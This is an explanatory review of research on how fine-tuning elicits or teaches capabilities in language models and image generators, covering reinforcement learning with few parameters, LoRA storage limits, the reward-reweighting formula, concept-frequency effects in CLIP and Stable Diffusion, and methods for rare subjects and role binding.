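Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further and trained only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Each number controls the strength of a fixed random change to the network. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights. Reinforcement learning on 7,500 school-level maths problems raised its accuracy on new problems from 76 to 91 percent, while training the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised it only to 83 percent. They suggest that a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one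 bit, nearly all of it relevant, while a written solution also contains wording and other details that the model has to store.

The gain of 15 points may exaggerate the model's improvement in mathematics. In another table in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88 percent on these problems, a baseline taken from earlier work, so prompting or answer format could account for much of the difference. The evidence from harder problems is more convincing. Across six sets of maths problems, training 13 parameters raised average accuracy from 40 to 50 percent, about two thirds of the gain from training every weight. Morris and colleagues also note that similar problems may have appeared in the Qwen models' pretraining data, which would help explain why these models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models did.

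Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been through earlier fine-tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) suggests that this matters a great deal. The paper measures how long a program has to be to bring a given model to a target score. Strong performance often took megabytes or gigabytes for models fresh from pretraining, but less than a kilobyte could be enough after later training. Twenty-six bytes may therefore have worked because earlier fine-tuning had already provided most of the training the model needed.

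### Checking that prior ability is the cause

*Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, applies EDL to language models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. To reach comparable performance, elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching, often only a few bits from a single example.

Classing a task as elicitation because it took little information would make this result circular, so the researchers changed what the model knew beforehand. In their preview of these experiments, Donoway and colleagues report that they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The earlier training turned teaching into elicitation and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they randomly shuffled the answers, EDL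 fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

The intervention is good evidence that prior ability reduces the information needed. A low EDL is weaker evidence of a hidden ability in a model whose pretraining data nobody can search, because some new things are easy to learn. For example, a model that can draw blue circles could learn from one or two examples that "blicket" means a blue circle. The EDL would be small even though the word was new to the model.

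### When LoRA falls short

Dividing EDL by the number of trainable weights can help predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. According to Donoway and colleagues, LoRA falls behind once the model has absorbed about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight in elicitation, or more than about 1 bit per trainable weight in teaching. For an adapter (the matrices LoRA adds to the model) with 65,536 trainable weights, these limits are roughly 650 to 6,500 bits for elicitation and 65,000 bits for teaching.

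If the limits reflected only how much the adapter can store, they should be the same for both. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this storage directly. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each containing 704 bits. Learning one random sequence doesn't help predict another, so any improvement in prediction must come from stored information. On a small language model, the adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored about 50 percent more than adapters of similar size on the attention layers.

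A lack of storage in the adapter could plausibly explain the limit for teaching, which is within a factor of about three of the measured maximum. Details of the training examples that don't help with new ones also take up some of the space. But the limit for elicitation is at most a twentieth of the maximum, so the adapter can't be full at that point. Donoway and colleagues suggest that in elicitation the model has little left to learn from the data. They leave the theoretical basis of both limits open.

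Storage is unlikely to stop a developer from adding a few rare concepts. According to Morris and colleagues, the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million trainable numbers. If each number stores 1 bit, the adapter could hold the birthplaces of 300,000 people, assuming each birthplace is one of about a thousand equally likely cities and so takes 10 bits. Filling an adapter takes time, however. In Tan and colleagues' small model, adapters held 14 to 34 percent less information after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000.

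### Rewards reweight what the model already produces

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for fine-tuning on examples, and they write that reinforcement learning needs further work. For training with rewards there is an older result, which describes how the probabilities of answers change when a penalty discourages the model from leaving the base model behind. For a given prompt, training looks for the distribution q over answers y that maximises

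average of R(y) − β × average of log(q(y)/p₀(y)).

R(y) is the reward for answer y, p₀(y) is y's probability under the base model, and both averages are over answers drawn from q. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets its weight.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the quantity

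R(y) − β × [log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + 1]

must have the same value for every answer. Solving for q(y) shows that it is proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, and β is 0.1, the factor for the right answer is exp(10), or about 22,000. If β is 0.05, the factor is about 485 million.

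| Old probability of the right answer | New probability, β = 0.1 | New probability, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0.995 | nearly 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69 | nearly 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries can thus become almost perfect without producing anything it couldn't produce before. Li and Liu use the formula to explain why such improvements can look abrupt. A rare answer becomes more likely than a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer it originally was, so a small change in β can change which answer is more likely.

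*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that reweighting also preserves the proportions among equally good answers. If the base model finds one correct solution nine times as often as another, the trained model does too. An image generator rewarded for any blue panda would therefore draw more blue pandas, but in the same mix of poses and styles as the few it drew before.

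### Where the formula departs from real training

The formula describes the best possible outcome for a single prompt, not what a training run achieves. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the base model gives every answer some probability, as language models in effect do, so the bottom row of the table is a limiting case. In practice, the difficulty is finding the right answer at all. For their harder maths problems, Morris and colleagues set β to 0.001 and sampled eight answers per problem in each of three passes. With a penalty this small, the formula would make even a one-in-a-million answer almost certain. But 24 samples have only a 24-in-a-million chance of including that answer, and training can't reward an answer the model never produces.

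Tan and colleagues planted number codes in the training data as secrets. Fine-tuning on that text stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit secrets. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model produced the secrets too rarely to earn a reward for them.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. Success on easy problems may therefore make the model better at harder ones it has never solved, or it may damage unrelated abilities, particularly when β is zero and nothing keeps the model near its starting point.

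### What takes training beyond reweighting

Li and Liu call their account a free-energy perspective because the training objective has the same form as free energy in physics, with low energy standing for high reward. They extend it to fine-tuning on examples by assigning low energy to outputs that are more likely among the examples than under the base model. This is possible whenever the base model gives the examples some probability. Almost any result of fine-tuning a language model then counts as reweighting, so the formula alone can't distinguish elicitation from teaching.

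Li and Liu therefore call it capability creation when training lets a model produce, within a realistic budget, behaviour that the base model could not. Besides tools and new data, this can come from search that keeps promising partial solutions and builds on them, rewards for useful intermediate steps, or checkers that filter out bad steps.

Search can find solutions that a model would almost never produce by ordinary sampling, and the model can then train on them. For example, if a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right one time in ten, it produces the whole solution about once in ten billion tries. If a checker confirms each correct step and the search continues from there, the model needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all.

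Li and Liu report no experiments and give no single way to measure what is within reach. Their test also classifies some cases oddly. Suppose a model doesn't know a person's birthday and treats all 365 dates as equally likely. It will guess the right date in a few hundred tries, and with β = 0.1 a reward would raise that date's probability from 0.3 to 98 percent. This is elicitation by Li and Liu's test because the model could already produce the date, even though it learned which date was right only from the reward. EDL handles the case better when the training uses examples, because it counts about 8.5 bits for the right date the first time the date appears.

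The model that drew small triangles instead of small circles may still have drawn a small circle occasionally. If it did so once in a hundred tries, Okawa and colleagues' 50 images per class would contain none about 60 percent of the time. A few thousand images would show whether the model ever drew one, but Okawa and colleagues did not report such a check. If it did, the reweighting formula implies that a reward for circles could make them common. Otherwise, the developer would have to supply pictures of small circles or find some other way to lead the model to them.

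## Concept frequency and performance in models trained on web data

Some concepts occur millions of times in web data and others hardly at all. Retraining a large model with more or fewer examples of each concept would cost too much, so researchers mostly count how often concepts occur in a public training set and compare the counts with a finished model's performance on each concept.

### Counting concepts in captions and images

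Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) carried out the main early study of this kind on images, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests appeared in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. They reduced words to their dictionary forms and looked for captions that contained every word of a concept's name, and they searched the images with RAM++, a network that tags images. They counted an example only if both searches found the concept, which guards against captions that don't match their images. In 5 to 36 percent of examples, depending on the training set, the caption and the image had no concept in common.

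They tested 24 image generators and ten versions of CLIP, a model that recognises images but does not generate them. CLIP turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, and is trained to make each picture's list similar to its caption's. To classify a picture, a program compares its list with the list for each possible class name and chooses the closest.

CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of times the concept appeared in the training data. This relation held when researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it also held in a model trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

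### Reading the log-linear relation

If f is the number of examples of a concept, the relation is

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(f),

so b is the gain from ten times as many examples. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for one CLIP network trained on four datasets. The columns group concepts by their count in that dataset.

| Training set | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
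| CC-3M (3 million images) | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

In the last row, accuracy rises by 18.6 points over three tenfold steps, so b is about 6. A concept with 10 examples needs 90 more to gain 6 points, while one with 1,000 needs 9,000 more. Doubling the examples adds a little under 2 points at either level. Udandarao and colleagues describe this pattern when they write that steady improvement takes exponentially more data. The line is approximate, because the individual steps in that row range from 4 to 9 points.

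The rest of the training data evidently also helps a model learn a rare concept. In the column for concepts with 100 to 1,000 examples, accuracy is 27.5 percent for the smallest training set and 61.3 percent for the largest, even though those examples are a far smaller share of the largest set. The comparison is rough because the column contains different concepts for each dataset. A network can presumably learn about beaks and feathers from common birds and apply this to a rare one. It could not do the same with the invented biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

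CLIP trained on LAION-400M also scored 52 percent on concepts with a count of zero. Udandarao and colleagues note that their search misses some examples, so the training data may still contain these concepts. Either way, a count of zero is poor evidence that a model lacks a capability.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that concept frequency affects CLIP's performance less than that of ordinary image classifiers, and that the effect on CLIP weakens as the training set grows. One reason is that an ordinary classifier compares each picture with all classes at every training step, so common classes dominate, while CLIP compares it only with the captions in the same batch. When Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on a random subset of the classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the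 level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions.

### Rare objects and faces

To test models directly on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues assembled "Let It Wag!", which contains 130,000 pictures of 290 concepts that are among the rarest in LAION-400M. Half of the concepts have fewer than 100 examples there. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. One model trained on LAION-400M had 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet and 33 percent on Let It Wag!, and the best model on the new test had 83 percent on ImageNet and 72 percent on Let It Wag!.

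Rarity may not account for the whole drop. The set includes many bird species, such as the Cassin's finch, and aircraft models, such as the A310, that are hard to tell from similar ones even with plenty of examples. A fairer test would compare rare birds and aircraft with common ones.

The evidence on image generators is more limited. Udandarao and colleagues relied largely on automatic scores for how attractive a picture is and how well it fits the prompt, and existing human ratings showed no consistent trend. They therefore ran a small study of public figures. They took names from Wikidata, an online database, and counted how often each appeared in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images of 360 people spread across the range of frequencies. Six volunteers compared each image with a photograph and judged whether it showed the right person.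 Their ratings also rose roughly with the logarithm of the count. Faces suit this test because a model can't infer what one person looks like from pictures of others.

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images Stable Diffusion needs before it begins to produce a recognisable face or artistic style. They generated 1,000 images for each of 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 art styles, and measured their similarity to the training images. They then used an algorithm to find the first sudden rise in similarity, which came at 234 to 527 training images for faces and 112 to 241 for styles, depending on the set and the model version.

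A jump at a few hundred images may be compatible with a smooth logarithmic rise. An algorithm that looks for jumps can place one in a curve that rises gradually, and averaging over wide ranges of frequency can hide a real jump. Verma and colleagues also measured similarity, whereas the volunteers judged identity. Neither study establishes whether generators have a true threshold for faces.

### Facts and the documents that contain them

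Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did the corresponding early work on language models in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They checked 300 documents matched in this way and found that a third contained the answer and another 27 percent contained something relevant. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 matching documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000, a gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in matching documents.

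To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered the questions when given the relevant text. People did best on questions about the rarest facts. This makes it unlikely that those questions are confusing, though it doesn't show that the facts are equally easy to memorise.

They also tested for causation by changing the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large web text dataset. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every matching document and trained a second model on the remaining data. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents. Training on those documents therefore contributes to the model's knowledge, although the second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which may explain some of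 the drop.

The experiment provides the least evidence about rare facts. Both models did badly on questions with few documents, so deleting those documents could not lower performance much. The experiment also compares training on all of a question's documents with training on none, so it doesn't measure how much a model improves when the number of documents rises from 10 to 100.

Later studies using public training data also found a correlation between frequency and performance. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found it across languages in OLMo, an open language model, from early in training. *LMEnt* (2025) also found that frequency alone does not determine when a model learns or forgets a fact. For example, its models did better when the training text explicitly mentioned both parts of a fact.

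Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from their results that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) weights to match people on rare questions. Newer models have made that forecast look far too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 language models on 2,150 such facts. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and asking it to complete the statement or answer a question about it. They then checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions, such as where a band first played and which band first played there.

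The table shows the results for Gemini-3-Pro. Popular facts come from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and rare facts come from the least visited fifth. The last two rows cover only stored facts.

| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain when the model reasons before answering | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

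Popular and rare facts therefore differ mostly in how well the model recalls them. These facts are already in the model, and better prompting or more reasoning can often help it recall them. Fine-tuning that did the same would be elicitation.

However, page visits are only a proxy for frequency in the training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that a different proxy, how often something appears in Wikidata, had a correlation of only 0.29 with actual counts in one large training set. Any fact with a Wikipedia page is also fairly well documented, so the results provide little evidence about a private person's birthday or a product that few pages mention.

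### Do single counts predict combinations?

A model that could freely combine familiar concepts would need examples of each concept but not of each pair. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested whether CLIP can do this, using photographs of object combinations that never occurred in its training data. CLIP found the right photograph for a caption about as well with these new combinations as with known ones, but it did slightly worse with the new ones when finding the right caption for a photograph.

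The counts of the individual objects predicted success on the new combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues summarised these counts with the geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their counts. If one object has 100 examples and the other has a million, the mean is 10,000. Adding 100 examples of the rare object raises the mean as much as adding a million of the common one, so Wiedemer and colleagues advise developers to balance how often objects appear in a dataset.

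Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that pairs matter too. They measured how much more often two words share a caption than chance would predict:

PMI = log [p(both words) / (p(first word) × p(second word))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often each occurs overall, so a pair does not score low just because its words are rare. Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and asked CLIP to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5 percent with the highest. The image generator might draw unusual pairs badly, which could explain some of this gap, but the gap was still 10 points when they pasted small pictures of other objects into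 real photographs.

Both results can hold because the tasks differ. When a caption lists several objects, CLIP can match each one separately, whereas in Qu and Xie's test the second object is a distraction. Wiedemer and colleagues also called a combination new if no training example contained all of its objects, so a photograph of a dog, a bicycle and a bench could count as new even if every pair of those objects had appeared together in training. They tested only objects, not colours or actions that must be matched to the right object.

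Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, tested how well a model could find kitchen videos, filmed from the cook's point of view, from descriptions of actions such as "cut onion". On a standard retrieval score out of 100, their model reached 24.3 for verb-noun pairs that occurred in pretraining but only 14.9 for new pairs of familiar words, no better than for descriptions with an unfamiliar word. Among the pairs that occurred in pretraining, a pair's frequency predicted performance even after they controlled for the frequencies of its verb and noun. In the strongest of four comparisons, adding pair frequency raised the share of variation explained from 7 to 20 percent.

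### Other reasons why rare concepts do badly

Apart from Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment, these studies compare different concepts within a trained model. Rare concepts differ from common ones in more than frequency. Some are also harder, as with bird species. In the small counting models, large numbers were harder to draw even when they were as common as small ones.

Captions are also an unreliable guide to what images show. Verma and colleagues found that a person or style appeared in only about 60 percent of the images whose captions named it. Cacee Cobb has 706 images in the training data, above the threshold for celebrities, but Stable Diffusion draws her poorly. She is alone in only six of those images, so the network may never have learned which face belongs to the name. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) cautions that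 caption counts reflect both how common a thing is and what people choose to write about.

Synonyms and ambiguous words also distort the counts. Stable Diffusion drew the actress Thandiwe Newton well, although Verma and colleagues had found only 172 images of her. A search for her other name, Thandie Newton, found 12,177 more. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses such synonyms to improve prompts, for example by replacing "cash machine" with the more common "ATM". If accuracy rises with the new word, the model could already recognise the object, and the original name caused the failure. For common words, the usual problem is ambiguity. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "bar", help to explain why accuracy sometimes dips at the highest counts. A count for "bar" may include both pubs and metal rods.

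These errors bias the results in different directions. If rare concepts are also harder, frequency looks more important than it is. Missed aliases make it look less important, because they make well-known people look rare.

How often a concept appears in the training data can also correlate with the correct answer to a question about it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found a correlation of 0.62, on logarithmic scales, between a country's area and how often it is mentioned in OLMo-2-13B's training data. A model that always picked the more frequently mentioned country as the larger would often be right without knowing either area.

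### What the counts imply for fine-tuning

Concept counts can help a developer decide which concepts to test first, but not whether a failure calls for teaching or elicitation. A low score on a rare concept may come from a missing capability, an unfamiliar name or poor recall. Trying synonyms, several prompts and more reasoning is an easy way to check before collecting new data.

The log-linear relation also does not predict what fine-tuning will achieve, because it describes examples scattered through one long training run. Fine-tuning presents them together at the end, often many times over and at a different learning rate, and it can overwrite other abilities. If the relation did apply to fine-tuning, with b at 6, 100 new pictures would add about 6 points for a concept that had 10 examples and almost nothing for one that had 10,000.

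*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found nearly the reverse of that prediction when it continued the pretraining of several language models on documents with updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned new facts about a person or place was how often that person or place had occurred in the original pretraining data. Models briefly learned facts about frequent ones and then partly lost them, but learned little or nothing about rare ones. Earlier exposure may give a model knowledge it can connect new facts to. If so, the concepts that most need further training would also be the hardest to teach.

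Two of the studies of combinations also trained their models further. Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted objects, and the gap between usual and unusual pairs shrank from 10 points to 1 on new photographs edited the same way. On Qu and Xie's generated pictures, however, the link between PMI and accuracy stayed about as strong as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. The model had apparently learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual pairs in general.

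Guo and Wray added small layers to a model and trained them on kitchen videos, which raised the average retrieval score from 26.7 to 32.0. But the gap between the model's similarity scores for the right noun and a wrong one, as in "cut onion" against "cut tomato", fell from 0.222 to 0.054. The similarity scores are raw, so a change of scale could explain part of the fall. The retrieval score gives partial credit for a correct verb or noun alone, so it can rise even if the model gets no better at matching both.

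## Fine-tuning large image generators on rare concepts

A user's dog is an extreme case of a rare concept, because a public image generator has probably never trained on a picture of it. Personalisation methods add such a subject to an already trained generator using three to five photographs.

### Tying a new subject to a rare word

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues introduced one such method, Textual Inversion, in *An Image Is Worth One Word* (2022). A text-to-image model first turns each word of a caption into a list of roughly a thousand numbers. Textual Inversion adds an invented word and adjusts only that word's numbers until the model predicts the photographs well from captions containing it. The network's weights stay frozen, so the new word can only select something the network could already draw. The training is in effect a search for a better prompt, so it counts as elicitation even though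 the dog is new. Textual Inversion often captures a subject's general look but misses its exact shape.

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) changed the network itself. Each photograph of the subject was captioned with a rare token and the subject's class name, as in "a zwk dog". A rare token has little existing meaning for the new subject to displace. The word "dog" connects the subject to what the model has already learned about dogs, so the user can ask for an image of the dog swimming even if every photograph shows it on a sofa.

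If a developer trains only on these photographs, the model starts to draw the user's dog when prompted for any dog, and the dog keeps its poses from the photographs. Ruiz and colleagues therefore used the base model to generate pictures of ordinary dogs before fine-tuning, and mixed these into the training data. Like mixing in old data, this guards against overwriting, but it doesn't require access to the pretraining data. It directly protects only the wider class, in this case dogs, because that is what the generated pictures show.

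DreamBooth both teaches the model new information and elicits abilities it already has. The dog's markings are new, while the model's ability to draw the dog swimming or wearing a hat comes from pretraining. The method has most trouble combining the subject with other things. Ruiz and colleagues report that the model sometimes fails to draw an unusual setting, perhaps because such subjects and settings rarely appeared together in the pretraining data. The setting can also alter the subject, for example by changing a backpack's colour, and prompts that resemble the original photographs can produce near copies of them.

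Learning a new word for an action is harder than learning one for an object. *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (Malakouti and Kovashka, 2025) tested ReVersion, a 2024 method that learns a word for the relation between two things. After training on ordinary scenes such as a cat chasing a mouse, ReVersion failed to depict chasing even in ordinary pairings.

### Balancing common and rare concepts

A generator that can draw two things separately may still fail to draw them together. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) studies such failures in diffusion transformers trained from scratch on 31 million captioned images. To measure the effect of frequency, the researchers combined nouns of different frequencies into 15 pairs and wrote five captions for each. The model succeeded more often when the concepts were more common in its training data.

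They also fine-tuned a model on two pairs of concepts that, according to the paper, it had not seen before. No training image contained both concepts in a pair. Each run lasted 20,000 steps. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, then checked whether the generated images showed both concepts, related as the caption described.

| Pair | Images of the more common concept | Images of the rarer concept | Correct |
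|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

The small-model studies did not vary the number of examples and their share separately before fine-tuning, but this experiment does. Using five times as many images at the same ratio made no clear difference. Discarding 99 percent of the images of the more common concept, while keeping all 150 of the rarer one, nearly tripled the success rate. Each figure comes from only 25 captions, so a single caption changes it by four percentage points, but the gains from balance are too large for one or two captions to explain.

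The 10 to 1 skew for volcanoes and twins was hardly greater than the one that did little harm to colours and angles in Jeong and colleagues' small models. The results probably differ because the volcano and twin captions require a new combination. Repetition may matter too. With the number of steps fixed, the rarer concept made up about 1 percent of the training examples in the unbalanced piano set and half in the balanced one, so the model trained on each image of that concept about 50 times as often with the balanced set. A much longer run on the unbalanced set would show whether balance helps beyond the added repetition.

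If the base model really had not seen these concepts, fine-tuning taught it to draw them, and with balanced data it could also combine them more than half the time.

Discarding most of the data is impractical when a training set contains 20,000 concepts, so the researchers changed the loss instead. For a noisy picture x, let ε be the noise that training added and let ε̂ be the network's prediction of it. The new loss is

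|ε − ε̂(x, no caption)|^0.8 × |ε − ε̂(x, caption)|².

The right-hand factor is the ordinary loss. The left-hand factor is a weight, which training treats as a fixed number. Without a caption, the network's prediction is biased towards what is common in the data, so it tends to be less accurate where the picture shows something rare. If the error is four times as large on a submarine as on the grass beside it, the submarine gets about three times the weight. The method calculates a separate weight for each region of a picture, which suits captions that mention both common and rare things. However, an intricate but common object could presumably get a high weight too, because the weight measures how hard a region is to predict without a caption.

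The benchmark for this method, Inert-CompBench, has about 1,000 prompts. Each prompt combines a common concept with one that is at least 100 times rarer and seldom appears with it. The table also includes LC-Mis, an existing test of difficult combinations.

| Training | Inert-CompBench | LC-Mis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, four passes through the data | 44% | 46% |
| Ordinary loss for three passes, then the new loss for one | 46% | 52% |
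| New loss for all four passes | 57% | 63% |

If each prompt produced one image, the gain from fine-tuning on Inert-CompBench is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the hardest concepts need longer training. The fine-tuned model had only a quarter as much training with the new loss, so the comparison doesn't show that correcting an imbalance works less well during fine-tuning than during pretraining.

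Fine-tuning on a narrower dataset worked better. On images of ten common and rare concepts, the success rate on combinations was 33 percent with the ordinary loss, 49 percent with weights based on concept counts, and 66 percent with the new loss. In another run, on the unbalanced piano and submarine images, the new loss reached 72 percent after 10,000 steps, compared with 32 percent for the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss had reached only 16 to 20 percent in the 20,000-step runs on similar data, which suggests that these small tests are rough.

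### Who chases whom

Image generators also confuse who acts on whom. When a prompt asks for a mouse chasing a cat, they tend to draw a cat chasing a mouse. Malakouti and Kovashka found that the same models can draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is presumably rare as well. They conclude that rarity isn't the only cause, and that the common reverse scene interferes. The error resembles the one with small triangles in the experiment with coloured shapes. A network that always makes the cat the chaser will fit nearly all its training pictures of chases between cats and mice.

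Their fix, ReBind, trains the model on scenes related to a mouse chasing a cat, but never on that scene itself. A language model proposes scenes in which the mouse chases something else, such as a boy or a piece of cheese, and scenes in which something else chases the cat, such as a dog. DALL-E 3, a larger image generator, draws 20 pictures of each scene from detailed descriptions of positions and poses. A program then discards pictures that fit the reversed caption better than the intended one. LoRA trains Stable Diffusion XL on the remaining pictures for 1,000 steps, using short captions and gradually giving more weight to the scenes in which the mouse is the chaser.

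Malakouti and Kovashka tested ten actions, each with one common scene and its rare reverse. They had no access to the generators' training data, so they used language models and web searches to judge which scenes were common. To measure bias, they scored how well each picture fit the requested caption and the reversed caption, then subtracted the first score from the second. A positive bias means the picture looks more like the wrong scene.

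On the rare scenes, ReBind reduced the average bias from 23.1 to 7.9 points. Nearly all of the reduction came from the score for the reversed caption, which fell from 79.7 to 65.8. The score for the requested caption rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. Many of the new pictures may therefore show neither scene clearly, and Malakouti and Kovashka mention faults such as animals that merge into each other.

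According to the abstract, people preferred ReBind to other methods more than 78 percent of the time, but the detailed results are lower for most of those methods. People preferred ReBind in 78 percent of comparisons with RRNet, an earlier method for relations, 73 percent with DALL-E 3, and 69 percent with the unmodified Stable Diffusion XL. These comparisons used each method's three highest-scoring pictures per prompt, and they measured which picture people preferred, not how often either was correct.

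As a control, Malakouti and Kovashka fine-tuned the model directly on DALL-E 3 pictures of both the common and the rare scenes. The bias remained at 14.7 points, and they call direct fine-tuning ineffective. But DALL-E 3 has the same bias, so many of the pictures captioned as a mouse chasing a cat probably showed a cat chasing a mouse. A fair test would use correct pictures of the rare scene.

The test on unseen cases used a single model trained on six actions. The table gives the bias before and after ReBind for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). Each row covers only two or three scenes.

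| Test | Example | SDXL before | SDXL after | SD3 before | SD3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairing of trained participants | mouse chasing cat | 19.5 | 1.4 | 14.4 | 9.0 |
| New participants | zebra chasing tiger | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| New action similar to a trained one | mouse following cat | 9.5 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| Unrelated new action | baby feeding woman | 38.3 | 36.4 | 33.4 | 28.7 |

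ReBind worked best when the model had trained on the action and on both participants in their roles. For new participants, the base models had little bias to remove. Results for new actions were weak or mixed, and SD3 got worse at similar ones. The models seem to have learned that particular animals and people can take particular roles, but not a general rule for telling from a caption who acts on whom.

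In ReBind's main experiment, the fine-tuned model still drew cats chasing mice when asked, so it had not simply replaced one fixed pairing with another. However, its bias on common scenes rose from −26.3 to −16.9 points, meaning its pictures fitted the right caption less decisively.

Much of the improvement seems to come from eliciting an ability the model already had. Before fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion XL had a bias of −7.7 on scenes such as a mouse chasing a boy, so it could often assign the unusual roles. But DALL-E 3 is a stronger generator, and the smaller model may also have learned poses and arrangements from DALL-E 3's pictures that it couldn't draw before.

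### Rare combinations without training

In *Rare-to-Frequent*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) improved a model's images of rare combinations of concepts without changing its weights. When they asked Stable Diffusion 3 for flower-patterned animals, it did worse the rarer the animal was in a large web dataset. The results improved greatly when they started each picture with the prompt "flower-patterned bear", which the model draws easily as a toy bear, and switched to the intended animal after a few steps.

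In the full method, a language model finds rare combinations in the prompt and supplies a common substitute for each, such as "furry dog" for "furry frog". The image generator alternates between the original prompt and the substitute prompt during the early steps. The language model also sets when the alternation stops, based on how much fine detail the concept needs. On three sets of test prompts, the method improved the match between picture and prompt by up to 28.1 percentage points over other generators.

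Park, Kim and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which two numbers describe a picture, one for the attribute and one for the object. Correct pictures of furry frogs are centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The generator's pictures of furry frogs have the right centre, but their standard deviation for the attribute is 20 because it has trained on few furry frogs. Its pictures of furry dogs, which are common in the training data, have the right standard deviation of 1 but are centred on (0, 10).

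During generation, each prompt pulls the picture towards its own centre. The strength of the pull is the distance from the centre divided by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. A mixture with weight 0.8 on the frog and 0.2 on the dog gives a new variance for the attribute:

1 / (0.8/400 + 0.2/1) ≈ 4.95.

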